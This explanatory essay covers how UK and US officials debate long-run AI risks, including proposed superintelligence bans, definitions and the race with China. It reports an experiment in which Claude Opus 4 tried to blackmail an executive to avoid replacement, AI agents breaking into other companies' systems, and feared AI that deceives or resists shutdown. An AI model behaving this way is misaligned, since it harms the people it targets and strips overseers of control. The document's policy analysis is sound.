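# How Legislators and Officials Talk About the Long-Run Effects of Advanced AI

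## Terms, forums and kinds of official speech

Legislators, ministers and civil servants in many countries now speak publicly about what artificial intelligence may do once it becomes far more capable than it is today. They discuss mass job loss, power shifting between states or to a few companies, AI systems that nobody can switch off, and sometimes human extinction. These are long-run effects, as distinct from harms that AI already causes, such as deepfake fraud. Officials disagree about how likely the long-run effects are, how soon they could come and what governments should do about them. Different rules apply to debates, written answers and international declarations, and these rules affect how much anyone can infer from what officials say.

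A ten-minute exchange in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, contains much of the vocabulary that legislators and officials use. On 26 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the government what plans it had to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister for business and technology, began the government's reply by calling superintelligence "the subject of ongoing debate regarding its definition and whether it is achievable", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record of debates. She said the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, would help ministers spot emerging risks, and existing regulators would draw on its findings.

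Lord Hunt replied by quoting the head of MI5, the domestic security service, who had spoken of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", and the AI Security Institute, which had described a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". He urged ministers to start talking to other countries about safety controls. Baroness Lloyd agreed that the Institute's research was serious and that international work was critical, but said regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI at the point where people use it. Lord St John of Bletso then asked what superintelligent AI might do to the economy and the labour market. Baroness Lloyd answered by citing the Institute's work on human control and did not mention jobs.

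### What the terms mean

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Speakers use the two terms interchangeably, and some use one or the other to mean something else.

Lord Tarassenko, a peer who sits with no party, tried to define the terms three days after Lord Hunt's question, in a debate that Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces. He borrowed a five-level scale from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Level 1 corresponds to an unskilled person, and level 5, which he equated with superintelligence, outperforms every human. The scale also separates narrow systems from general ones, so AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, already counts as superhuman in its field. Lord Tarassenko put the general systems of the time at level 1 and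 thought the next generation of models would probably reach what he called general AGI. Five days later Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative, told the same chamber that most experts expected AGI "between 2040 and 2045, if at all". Lord Ranger meant something quite different by AGI, which he had glossed as "the singularity", a name for the point at which machine progress escapes human understanding or control.

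ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a ban on superintelligence, defines the term by a system's danger instead of its ability. An amendment to a UK bill, published in the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". By that definition, a system with modest general abilities might qualify if it were very good at hacking, while a far more capable one that stayed under control would not. In the US, the administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI since 29 September 2026, so the phrase in a recent federal document may refer to an ordinary chatbot.

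Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The House of Lords Library, which briefs peers before debates, distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In the passive case, people stop exercising real oversight because the system's decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, because they trust the machine too much, or because competitors who automate more are pulling ahead. In the active case, the AI system itself undermines control. Its makers may have designed it to be hard to stop, or it may be misaligned, meaning its behaviour conflicts with what people intended. Officials now also apply the phrase to smaller events. The UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, raised "loss of control risks" in the context of a cyber security bill for services such as energy and drinking water, with examples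 that included the reporting of near misses.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Losing control of an AI system would not necessarily lead to either, but according to the Library, some experts think it could if the system had or gained control of something like weapons or the financial system. In the debate of 29 January, Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, warned of a risk of the second kind, a repressive global regime that states, companies or the AI itself might lock in for generations.

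### Where officials speak

Parliamentary rules vary from country to country. The British ones are well documented and cover the main types.

Lord Hunt's exchange was an oral question. Peers enter a ballot four weeks ahead, the winner sets the subject, and the government decides which minister will answer. Under the rules in UK Parliament's *Statements, questions and motions*, a chapter of the Lords' handbook of procedure, the minister's first answer should be no more than 75 words. Baroness Lloyd's was just over 90. Civil servants have weeks to prepare that answer, but ministers don't get the text of follow-up questions in advance and tend to answer them with settled policy. The handbook also bars opinion and argument from questions, though peers treat this rule loosely. In January 2026 the government's chief whip complained, in Westminster Brief's *Arrangement of Business*, of long contributions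 that were "often more statement-like". Parliament's glossary, *Questions (Parliamentary)*, acknowledges that members ask questions to press for action as well as to get information.

A minister's answers to Parliament must be accurate. The Ministerial Code, quoted in the Office of the Leader of the House of Commons' *Guide to Parliamentary Work* (2024) for civil servants, requires ministers to correct honest mistakes and expects those who knowingly mislead Parliament to offer their resignation. It does not require them to promise anything, and a statement such as Baroness Lloyd's that the government would "remain vigilant" is too vague to prove false.

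Written questions work in a similar way, except that the member gets one reply and cannot follow up on the spot. The same guide tells civil servants to answer the question asked and not to repeat existing policy lines, but they have not always done so on superintelligence. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces three answers that contain the same sentence. On 12 November 2025, Baroness Lloyd answered a question about powers over superintelligent AI that threatens national security. She began by noting "considerable debate and uncertainty" around AGI and superintelligence, and added that "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously". Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the same department, gave the House of Commons the identical sentence on 3 December in reply to a question about monitoring and regulation. Baroness Lloyd used it again on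 17 December in reply to a peer's question about risks. The sentence is the department's wording, so its three uses are not three separate judgements by ministers.

Debates give more room to backbenchers, the members who hold no government or party post. Lord Hunt's debate of 29 January was a "question for short debate", which peers can win by ballot. The opener gets ten minutes, the minister gets twelve at the end, and the others share the rest, which was four minutes each that day. There is no vote. Longer Lords debates are usually on a motion that the House "takes note" of a subject, and agreeing to such a motion decides nothing. A resolution, if passed, expresses the formal opinion of the House, but resolutions are less common, according to the guide.

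In a committee hearing, a small group of members chooses the subject and outside witnesses do most of the talking. The chair opened the Business and Trade Committee's hearing of 14 April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), by describing a global "frontier AI race" before either of the two academic witnesses had spoken. A hearing is evidence of the committee's framing as well as the witnesses' views, and neither binds the government. A committee can also publish recommendations, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights did on harms already under way in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), and the government then has two months to respond. Ministers' replies to committees can be very guarded. When Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, wrote in September 2026 to ask about AI regulation, Narayan (2026) replied that the government was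 keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The US Congress has no question time, so hearings matter more there.

A private member's bill is a draft law from a legislator who is not a minister. Few become law, although introducing one looks like the strongest commitment a backbencher can make. Of the 2,516 introduced between 2010 and 2024, 110 became law, according to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*. Some never have a full text, UK Parliament notes. Members often use them to press for a change in government policy. The Labour MP Alex Sobel brought forward the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. ControlAI wrote its text, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government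 would not support the bill but was "exploring" narrower measures. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change his mind, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The bill was unlikely to become law, but it got dozens of legislators to put their names to a position.

Governments can also choose their own subject and timing, for example by issuing a written ministerial statement. In the statement of 12 October 2026, Narayan made the firmest commitment on the most familiar problem, weaknesses in government software, announcing an extension of a programme that had used AI to find and address 1,352 of them. The government was still "developing our plans" for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm and, on loss of control in essential services, was "considering" how to strengthen the rules.

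Discussion papers call for similar care because they may not give the government's views. A white paper sets out the government's own proposals, but a commissioned report gives only the views of whoever wrote it until ministers publish a response. The House of Lords Library gives the example of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, an independent report that recommended continued support for the AI Security Institute. The government accepted this advice in January 2025 and said it intended to give the Institute a basis in statute. A year later, the Institute's safety tests still relied on voluntary agreements with companies, as Lord Tarassenko reminded the House. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the international equivalent. Governments mandated the series and 29 of them nominated advisers, but the experts had full discretion over the content, so the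 findings do not represent the position of those 29 governments.

At a summit, the host government sets the agenda, diplomats negotiate a text and each government decides whether to sign. The Bletchley declaration of 2023, from the first AI safety summit, referred to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Library classes the UK's undertakings at Bletchley and at the 2024 Seoul summit as non-statutory principles, so no British court will enforce them. Unlike a backbench speech, they still commit the whole government in front of other governments. A government also acts publicly when it declines to sign, as the UK did in Paris in 2025.

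### What each kind of speech is evidence of

Claims change as they pass from one kind of speech to another. On 3 February 2026 Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked when superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong, answering for the government, said that "some experts" believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), Baroness Berger then thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was "expected to emerge over the course of the next couple of years". Within a minute she had turned a view he attributed to some experts into something close to a government forecast, and he did not correct her.

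The MI5 warning was repeated in a similar way. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, MI5's director general, spoke of "potential future risks" and then said he would choose his words carefully, given "the risk of hype and scaremongering". Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, kept the full phrase in the formal question for a debate on 8 January 2026. In his speech, as printed by Parallel Parliament (2026), he began the quotation at "risks", leaving out "potential future".

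Lord Fairfax called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" and thanked ControlAI for its help with the speech. The speech is good evidence of what he was willing to say under his own name, weaker evidence that he reached the view unaided, and no evidence of government policy. A minister's prepared answer shows the position the department was ready to defend, not what the minister believes. A minister could have read out Baroness Lloyd's reply of 26 January whether they privately expected superintelligence by 2030 or thought it a fantasy. A change in the department's position is significant, but identifying one requires comparing statements of the same kind. Narayan's October statement sounds more worried than the January answer, perhaps partly because a minister announcing new measures needs a problem for them to solve. A signed declaration shows only what a government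 could accept jointly with others, and a vague sentence in one may have been the most that the delegations could agree on.

Anyone who counts speeches about AI therefore has to decide first which kinds belong in the same count.

### Four positions

Most official talk about the long-run effects of AI draws on four positions, and peers voiced all of them on the afternoon of 29 January. Lord Hunt and Baroness Foster wanted an international agreement to halt or prohibit the development of superintelligence. Lord Markham, a Conservative, thought that whoever built it first would probably take everything, and he worried more about North Korea building it than about the West doing so. Lord Strasburger feared that a small group in control of superintelligence could leave most people "obsolete and politically powerless". Others who share the concern about work and concentrated power focus on jobs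 or on dependence on a few foreign companies. Baroness Lloyd defended regulating AI according to its uses.

One politician may hold several of these views at once. Lord Strasburger proposed a moratorium to address concentrated power, and Lord Hunt also supported a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, called a moratorium "highly desirable" but doubted the United States would agree to one, so she argued for company reporting and audits. Baroness Lloyd made the case for regulating uses of AI, then closed by saying that Britain's ambition to lead the world in developing it would "keep us safest of all".

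## The case for banning or pausing superintelligence

In September 2026 legislators in London and Washington introduced bills that would make it a crime to build superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented his to the House of Commons on 8 September. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House of Representatives, introduced theirs on 23 September. All three make a similar argument. AI companies say they are building systems that will surpass people, and admit that they may not be able to control them. If control fails, the harm may be impossible to undo. They conclude that governments have to act before anyone can prove the danger, because by the time there is proof, a system might already have escaped.

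### Why supporters want a ban

Supporters often cite the AI companies themselves as evidence of what is coming. In the Lords debate of 29 January 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Lord Hunt quoted Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who had warned that week that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power". An executive who calls his own product dangerous seems to be speaking against his interests, so people who can't judge the technology for themselves give the warning weight. But a company also benefits from seeming close to building something immensely powerful. The executives also don't draw the same conclusion as Lord Hunt. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) lists Amodei among industry leaders who want more government oversight, which is much less than a ban.

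Sanders again cites the companies to support the claim that they may lose control. A press release from his office on 3 September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites promises by three of them. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause or delay new models if the technology outpaced its safeguards, and in 2025 Meta and OpenAI said they would stop development in similar circumstances. Sanders and Casar complain that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour its promise, even after AI agents from all three broke into other companies' systems. The promises were conditional, and no company has conceded that the condition has been met, so they show only that the companies think loss of control is possible. The break-ins are stronger evidence, because they involved far weaker systems than the ones the bill would ban and OpenAI still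 took nearly two weeks to notice.

Sobel made the claim about irreversible harm most vividly. In the speech introducing his bill, quoted in the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, he said superintelligence would be an entity rather than a tool, able to improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. He called it "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". If it could resist shutdown, a government might not be able to withdraw it the way it can withdraw a bad medicine or ground a faulty aircraft.

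Some supporters of a ban describe a different kind of harm. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Sanders warned of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and of dangers to democracy and the financial system. People have recovered from nuclear accidents and pandemics, despite terrible losses. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, went much further, saying the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Regulators usually learn from accidents, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it, so the case for acting early is much stronger if Scholz is right about the kind of harm.

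In environmental policy this reasoning is called the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action when the damage could be serious or irreversible. Sanders put it less formally in a statement quoted in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), saying that a driver racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes", not just ease off the accelerator. A legislator can accept this argument without thinking catastrophe is likely. One who put the chance at one in ten could still decide that no company should take that chance on the public's behalf.

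Precaution can also count against a ban, because delay can harm people, such as patients who would have benefited from a drug that AI might have discovered. Casar and Sobel reply that they want to keep most of AI. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause every system and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, and Sobel spoke of "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity". They could add that a legislature can repeal an unnecessary ban, whereas nobody may be able to undo the release of a superintelligence. How much the public would give up depends on whether the law can separate superintelligence from the AI that Casar and Sobel want to keep.

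### How they argue it in debate

Parliamentary debates rarely set out the whole argument in order. On 10 December 2025 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on the motion "That this House has considered AI safety" in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. MPs cannot vote on the topic of a debate held there, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025). Mohamed called AI "the new frontier of humanity" and stressed how fast it was developing. In the transcript on Westminster Brief, a plea to act before AI becomes "a future force of destruction" is immediately followed by a complaint about electricity use. The House heard that UK data centres already used 2.5% of the country's electricity and that their consumption might rise fourfold by 2030. An MP can worry about AI safety in this broad sense without wanting a ban.

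Lord Hunt opened the January debate by saying that Britain ranked third in the world for AI investment and that he understood why ministers did not want to seem to be overregulating. He then asked for an international agreement and for safeguards that would let the development of superintelligence proceed "only in a safe and controllable manner". On its own, that phrase would allow development under strict conditions. It amounts to a ban only if nobody can meet those conditions, which is roughly what Sobel believes.

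Sobel seems to have moved from regulation towards prohibition over the following months. In *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, December 2025), he complained that the government had not yet introduced the binding rules for the most powerful AI models that Labour's manifesto had promised. Many of his allies still support that less drastic demand. Writing for PoliticsHome in 2026, Sobel counted more than 125 parliamentarians in a coalition that calls superintelligence a security threat and wants binding regulation. Just over 70 signed the September letter asking the prime minister to back a ban.

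Supporters often compare superintelligence with nuclear weapons. Sanders and Casar justify the prison terms they propose by likening them to the penalties for unlawfully developing a nuclear weapon, and Sanders cites the arms treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. Supporters also compare AI with ordinary regulated industries. Casar says that the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", and that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments that reflect how much risk each company is willing to take. In civil aviation, for example, an airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers.

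The aviation comparison supports licensing, which works for aircraft because engineers have learned from a century of crashes what makes them safe. Nobody has comparable knowledge of superintelligence, so a regulator would not know what to certify. Supporters of a ban therefore turn to the nuclear comparison. However, the treaty Reagan signed in 1987 eliminated missiles that both sides could count and inspect, and AI software is much easier to copy and hide. The computing centres that train the largest models are more like missiles because they are large, expensive and few.

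A draft of Sanders's March 2026 bill for a moratorium on new data centres also named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, among those calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The draft quoted an earlier open letter that had asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Hinton and Bengio are well placed to judge whether anyone knows how to control such systems, but they have no special authority on whether a ban would work. The prohibition in the statement they signed would last only until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely, and strong public support, whereas the Sanders–Casar ban would be permanent.

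### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on less capable systems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary released with their announcement on 3 September, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. They had changed the wording by the time they introduced the bill. Stan reports that a system now has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or be able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

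The pause would apply to any "advanced" system that takes 10^25 (ten million billion billion) or more operations to train. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development began and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

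The department would also monitor systems throughout their development, with advice from a board of experts. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as overriding a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence built anyway. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution. The bill would also make it US policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, through treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls.

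Some AI company employees endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Cappelletti still thought it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Some people who share the sponsors' fears have not backed it either. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the campaign group the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach".

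### Sobel's bill

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK. Like ControlAI's earlier amendment, it defines superintelligence by its danger, as systems that can seriously damage national security because they are able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The bill would also have the government monitor and restrict developments that lead towards such systems. It would create new criminal offences, punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and require the government to seek a global ban.

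The *UK ASI Draft Bill*, from the campaign group ControlAI, credits Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, with helping the group write the text, and presents a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement. Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short slot to argue for a new law. According to Stan, its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was set for 13 November. Ministers had already refused to support it, so it had little chance of becoming law.

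The letter of 11 September went to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Its signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They ranged from John McDonnell, on the left of the Labour Party, to Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, which makes it harder to dismiss the ban as the cause of one faction. The letter also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to build a "coalition of the willing" for an international agreement.

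### Can a law define superintelligence?

Gizmodo called superintelligence "a nebulous term without a clear-cut definition" in its coverage of the Sanders–Casar bill. That vagueness is a serious problem for a law that could send people to prison, because engineers need to know in advance what is illegal.

The American definition compares AI with "human" performance, but people's abilities vary enormously. A system might beat the average adult in most domains and lose to a specialist in every one of them. Lord Tarassenko's scale in the January debate had separate levels for this reason. The sponsors' first version, of 3 September, was broader still. It covered AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, which is close to what most speakers call AGI, so it would have banned AGI as well. Even the later version covers systems well below what is usually meant by superintelligence.

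Sobel's definition avoids this comparison, but it is hard to know whether a system meets it. Unlike performance on examination questions, the ability to render the British government ineffective can't be tested safely. Prosecutors would have to rely on indirect evidence, and a developer could honestly deny that its system qualified until the system demonstrated that ability.

Supporters answer that the law can act on warning signs that appear earlier. In the American bill, these "superintelligence precursor characteristics" include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. The law would therefore apply well before a catastrophe, but it would also cover AI that already exists. Pinsent Masons mentions a recent case in which an AI tool used deceptive practices to achieve its objective. According to Roll Call,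 Casar described the bill as banning systems that display precursor characteristics. By that description, the bill may ban much of what companies now sell if the ability to deceive is enough on its own.

Laws often use vague terms and leave courts to settle their meaning. A UK legal taskforce examining liability for harm caused by AI expects the meaning of "reasonable skill and care" to evolve as the technology does. But courts apply that standard after harm has occurred, to decide who should pay compensation, and they can refine it case by case. Supporters of a ban believe the first harm from superintelligence may leave no chance to do that. A regulator that published tests and updated them every year could make either definition workable. The American bill has a department that could do this, so the definition matters less there than it would if judges had to apply it unaided.

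### Could anyone enforce it?

The 10^25 threshold is the most enforceable part of either proposal. A company has to plan a training run of that size months ahead, rent or build the computing power and pay a very large electricity bill, all of which an inspector can check. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure to decide which general-purpose models it presumes to pose systemic risks. But the amount of computation used to train a model doesn't measure how dangerous it is. By outside estimates, OpenAI passed the threshold with GPT-4, so the pause would stop work on every leading model and on many that nobody considers threatening. Better methods also let developers build more capable models with the same computation, so someone might eventually build a dangerous system below the threshold. The threshold would therefore have to fall over time, which would bring in more companies and make inspection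 harder.

In Britain, Sobel proposed a cruder measure with ControlAI's help. The amendment to a cyber security bill would let a minister order data centres to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it. Data centres are easy to find, so the power is credible against a system running in Britain, but it would not reach copies running abroad.

The provision for destroying a superintelligence is harder to reconcile with the sponsors' argument, because officials might not be able to destroy a system that can resist shutdown. The clause makes most sense for a system that has been built but not yet switched on, or one that is capable enough to meet the bill's definition but can still be controlled. For the systems Sanders fears most, the bill has to prevent them from being built, through the pause and the advance review of plans.

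How long the pause lasts also depends on politics. The pause ends once the department has its staff and rules, so Congress could prolong it for years by withholding funding, and a president who disliked it could end it quickly by pushing through weak rules.

### What one country's ban achieves

Opponents of strict rules in the United States argue that China would keep developing advanced AI. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. His remark that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments responds to companies that would rather regulate themselves, but not to the concern about China. Sanders addresses that concern more directly. He accepts that the two countries would have to cooperate and thinks they can, as Reagan and Gorbachev did. His bill would still impose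 the American pause first, and would not make it depend on what China does.

Sobel faces a similar problem on a smaller scale. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and a company barred from training a model in Britain could train it elsewhere. He does not claim a British law would be enough. The duty to negotiate, the G20 request and ControlAI's efforts to have legislators in other countries introduce similar bills all suggest that the domestic ban is meant as a way to start talks.

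Burnham has since taken up part of this programme. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a Prime Minister's Office news release of 30 November, he said that AI able to build itself without human control was bringing the world to "a dangerous tipping point". He promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda and to seek a "Manchester Compact" under which humans would always retain control. The compact's four proposed guardrails cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public confidence, and none of them prohibits a type of AI. Burnham now agrees with Sobel about much of the danger and about where to negotiate, which goes further than ministers did in January, but his compact would be considerably easier for other governments to sign than what Sobel proposes.

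Supporters have a reason to ban superintelligence at home even if no other country follows. Sobel told MPs that a superintelligent system developed within the UK's borders "would put our security in jeopardy", whoever owned it. If nobody can control such a system, its builder gains nothing by finishing first, and a country that stops removes one place where a disaster could begin, though it would still be exposed to a system that escaped from somewhere else. This reasoning depends entirely on the claim that nobody could control the system. Anyone who expects the builder to stay in control will think the ban gives a rival a decisive advantage.

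## The case for reaching advanced AI before rival states

On 15 September 2026, a week after Sobel presented his bill in London, US House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium on AI development. He told reporters that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China," according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He thought AI companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to.

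Those who want the United States to reach advanced AI first argue that it will decide which countries have the strongest economies and armed forces, and that China will build it whatever the United States does. If the United States slows down, they say, the technology will arrive in the hands of a government that Americans trust less than their own. Someone who holds this view can agree with Sanders that superintelligence might be catastrophic and still think that slowing down is the bigger mistake.

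### Power, and who gets it first

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, opened a hearing on 25 June 2025 by calling AI "the defining strategic asset of the 21st century" and saying the country was already in "a new Cold War" (House Select Committee on China, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Democrats on his committee talk in much the same way. Ritchie Torres of New York wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He expected the first country to reach superintelligence to become the superpower of the century and "set the rules for the rest of the world". At a hearing a year later, members of both parties again backed keeping the American lead (Quaggin, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, 2026).

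The Trump administration set out its version of this case in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to the plan, advanced computing power brings "both economic dynamism and novel military capabilities", so "denying our foreign adversaries access to this resource" is a matter of national security. Oren Cass, chief economist of the think tank American Compass, read this passage to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 as his own main message, then acknowledged that he had copied it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a softer line in September 2026. According to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, Bessent said AI laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China.

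Being first may matter less than Torres thinks. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did and still became a superpower. AI might be different if it can do AI research. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, told the June 2025 hearing that he understood AI systems would soon carry out their own research and development. In that case, a country a few months ahead could use its better systems to build even better ones, and its rivals might never catch up.

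The claim that China will build advanced AI regardless is harder to reconcile with what the same politicians say about how China builds it. At a hearing in April 2026, Moolenaar said that China was "dependent on our tech stack to continue their AI development", as Quaggin reported. In June 2025, Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, had called China a "fast follower". If they are right, an American pause would slow China too, because its companies would have less to copy. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz added that a fast follower will also speed up when the leader does, so the leader can't pull away just by going faster.

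A close follower could still overtake a leader that stopped completely, which is why people who want to win the race put so much effort into computer chips. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America's advanced chips the "keystone in this archway", in remarks reproduced by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told senators that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Denying China chips is a way to win without developing AI faster, and a big enough lead would give American developers time to be careful. Nobody in Congress has specified how big a lead would justify slowing down.

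### The hearing of 25 June 2025

The Select Committee's hearing was subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", and members spent most of its 100 minutes on that subject, but they also talked more about losing control of AI than the title would suggest. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, opened with a film clip that he introduced as *The Matrix* and said showed "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". Moments later he warned that China was trying to dominate AGI, by which he meant AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention, and that this AI would "surveil and suppress us". These are different dangers, because an AI army that had escaped human control would not be under China's control either.

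Mahnken said the United States could fail by letting China steal its innovations, or by taking "counsel of our fears" and slowing down until China overtook it. He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks.

Mark Beall runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and earlier helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He told members that the country was in two races. The first was with China for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, which he called "the ancient game of great power politics played with new pieces". The second was the race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of very advanced systems.

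Beall wanted to stop China from obtaining American technology, citing an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips there in the previous year. He also wanted to promote American AI through "deregulation and acceleration", and asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risks of weaponisation and loss of control. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he said, the United States should consider a narrow dialogue with Beijing, provided the two sides could find a way to verify any agreement.

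He was blunter in his written testimony, published by the House Select Committee on China, where he wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that the two countries "may need a treaty". He said neither aloud. He also didn't explain how to speed up in the first race without speeding up in the second, given that the same companies are running both with the same chips.

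Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, said that America could win the race to build powerful AI and that winning was "necessary, but not sufficient", because the country also had to get safety right. He used "powerful AI" to mean something like "a country of geniuses in a data center", which he thought companies could build by late 2026 or early 2027. He then described an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave the company's model Claude Opus 4 a job at a fictional company and access to emails. The emails implied that the fictional company would soon replace the model, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, Claude tried to blackmail the executive. Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests.

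"We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China," Clark went on, making the danger of losing control a reason to win. On this argument, if somebody is going to build a system that might turn on its makers, it should be the most careful developer. But the blackmail experiment is poor evidence that American companies are careful enough, since their own models failed it. When Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried, Clark said no, because the companies do this research and publish it. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. Anthropic also gains if Congress believes that American developers are both ahead and trustworthy. Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is much greater than Clark let on, complained that Clark "constantly pulled back from the brink".

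Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether getting safety right would make America lose the race. Clark compared safety research to airbags, which help to sell cars, and said there had been no trade-off so far. Mahnken said that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down. Clark was probably thinking of work that makes a model more reliable and so easier to sell, and Mahnken of measures that don't help sales, such as holding back a dangerous model for a year. Clark seemed to accept this distinction later, when Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked about compulsory outside checks for high-risk AI. Clark said the question showed the difficulty of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible" and that it was too early to decide.

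Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, thought the United States should win the race for advanced AI before negotiating. He wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI, but said it would be hard to "regulate from behind". Mahnken answered that the world was very far from such an agreement.

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, raised the strongest challenge to the race argument. She asked whether China or Russia could lose control of their own systems, with consequences for everyone "regardless of whether we get our own houses into order", and whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. Coming first wouldn't protect the United States from a Chinese loss of control unless China then stopped, and winning could itself lead to disaster if the United States lost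 control of its own system. Tokuda had run out of time and asked for written answers, so none of the witnesses replied in the room.

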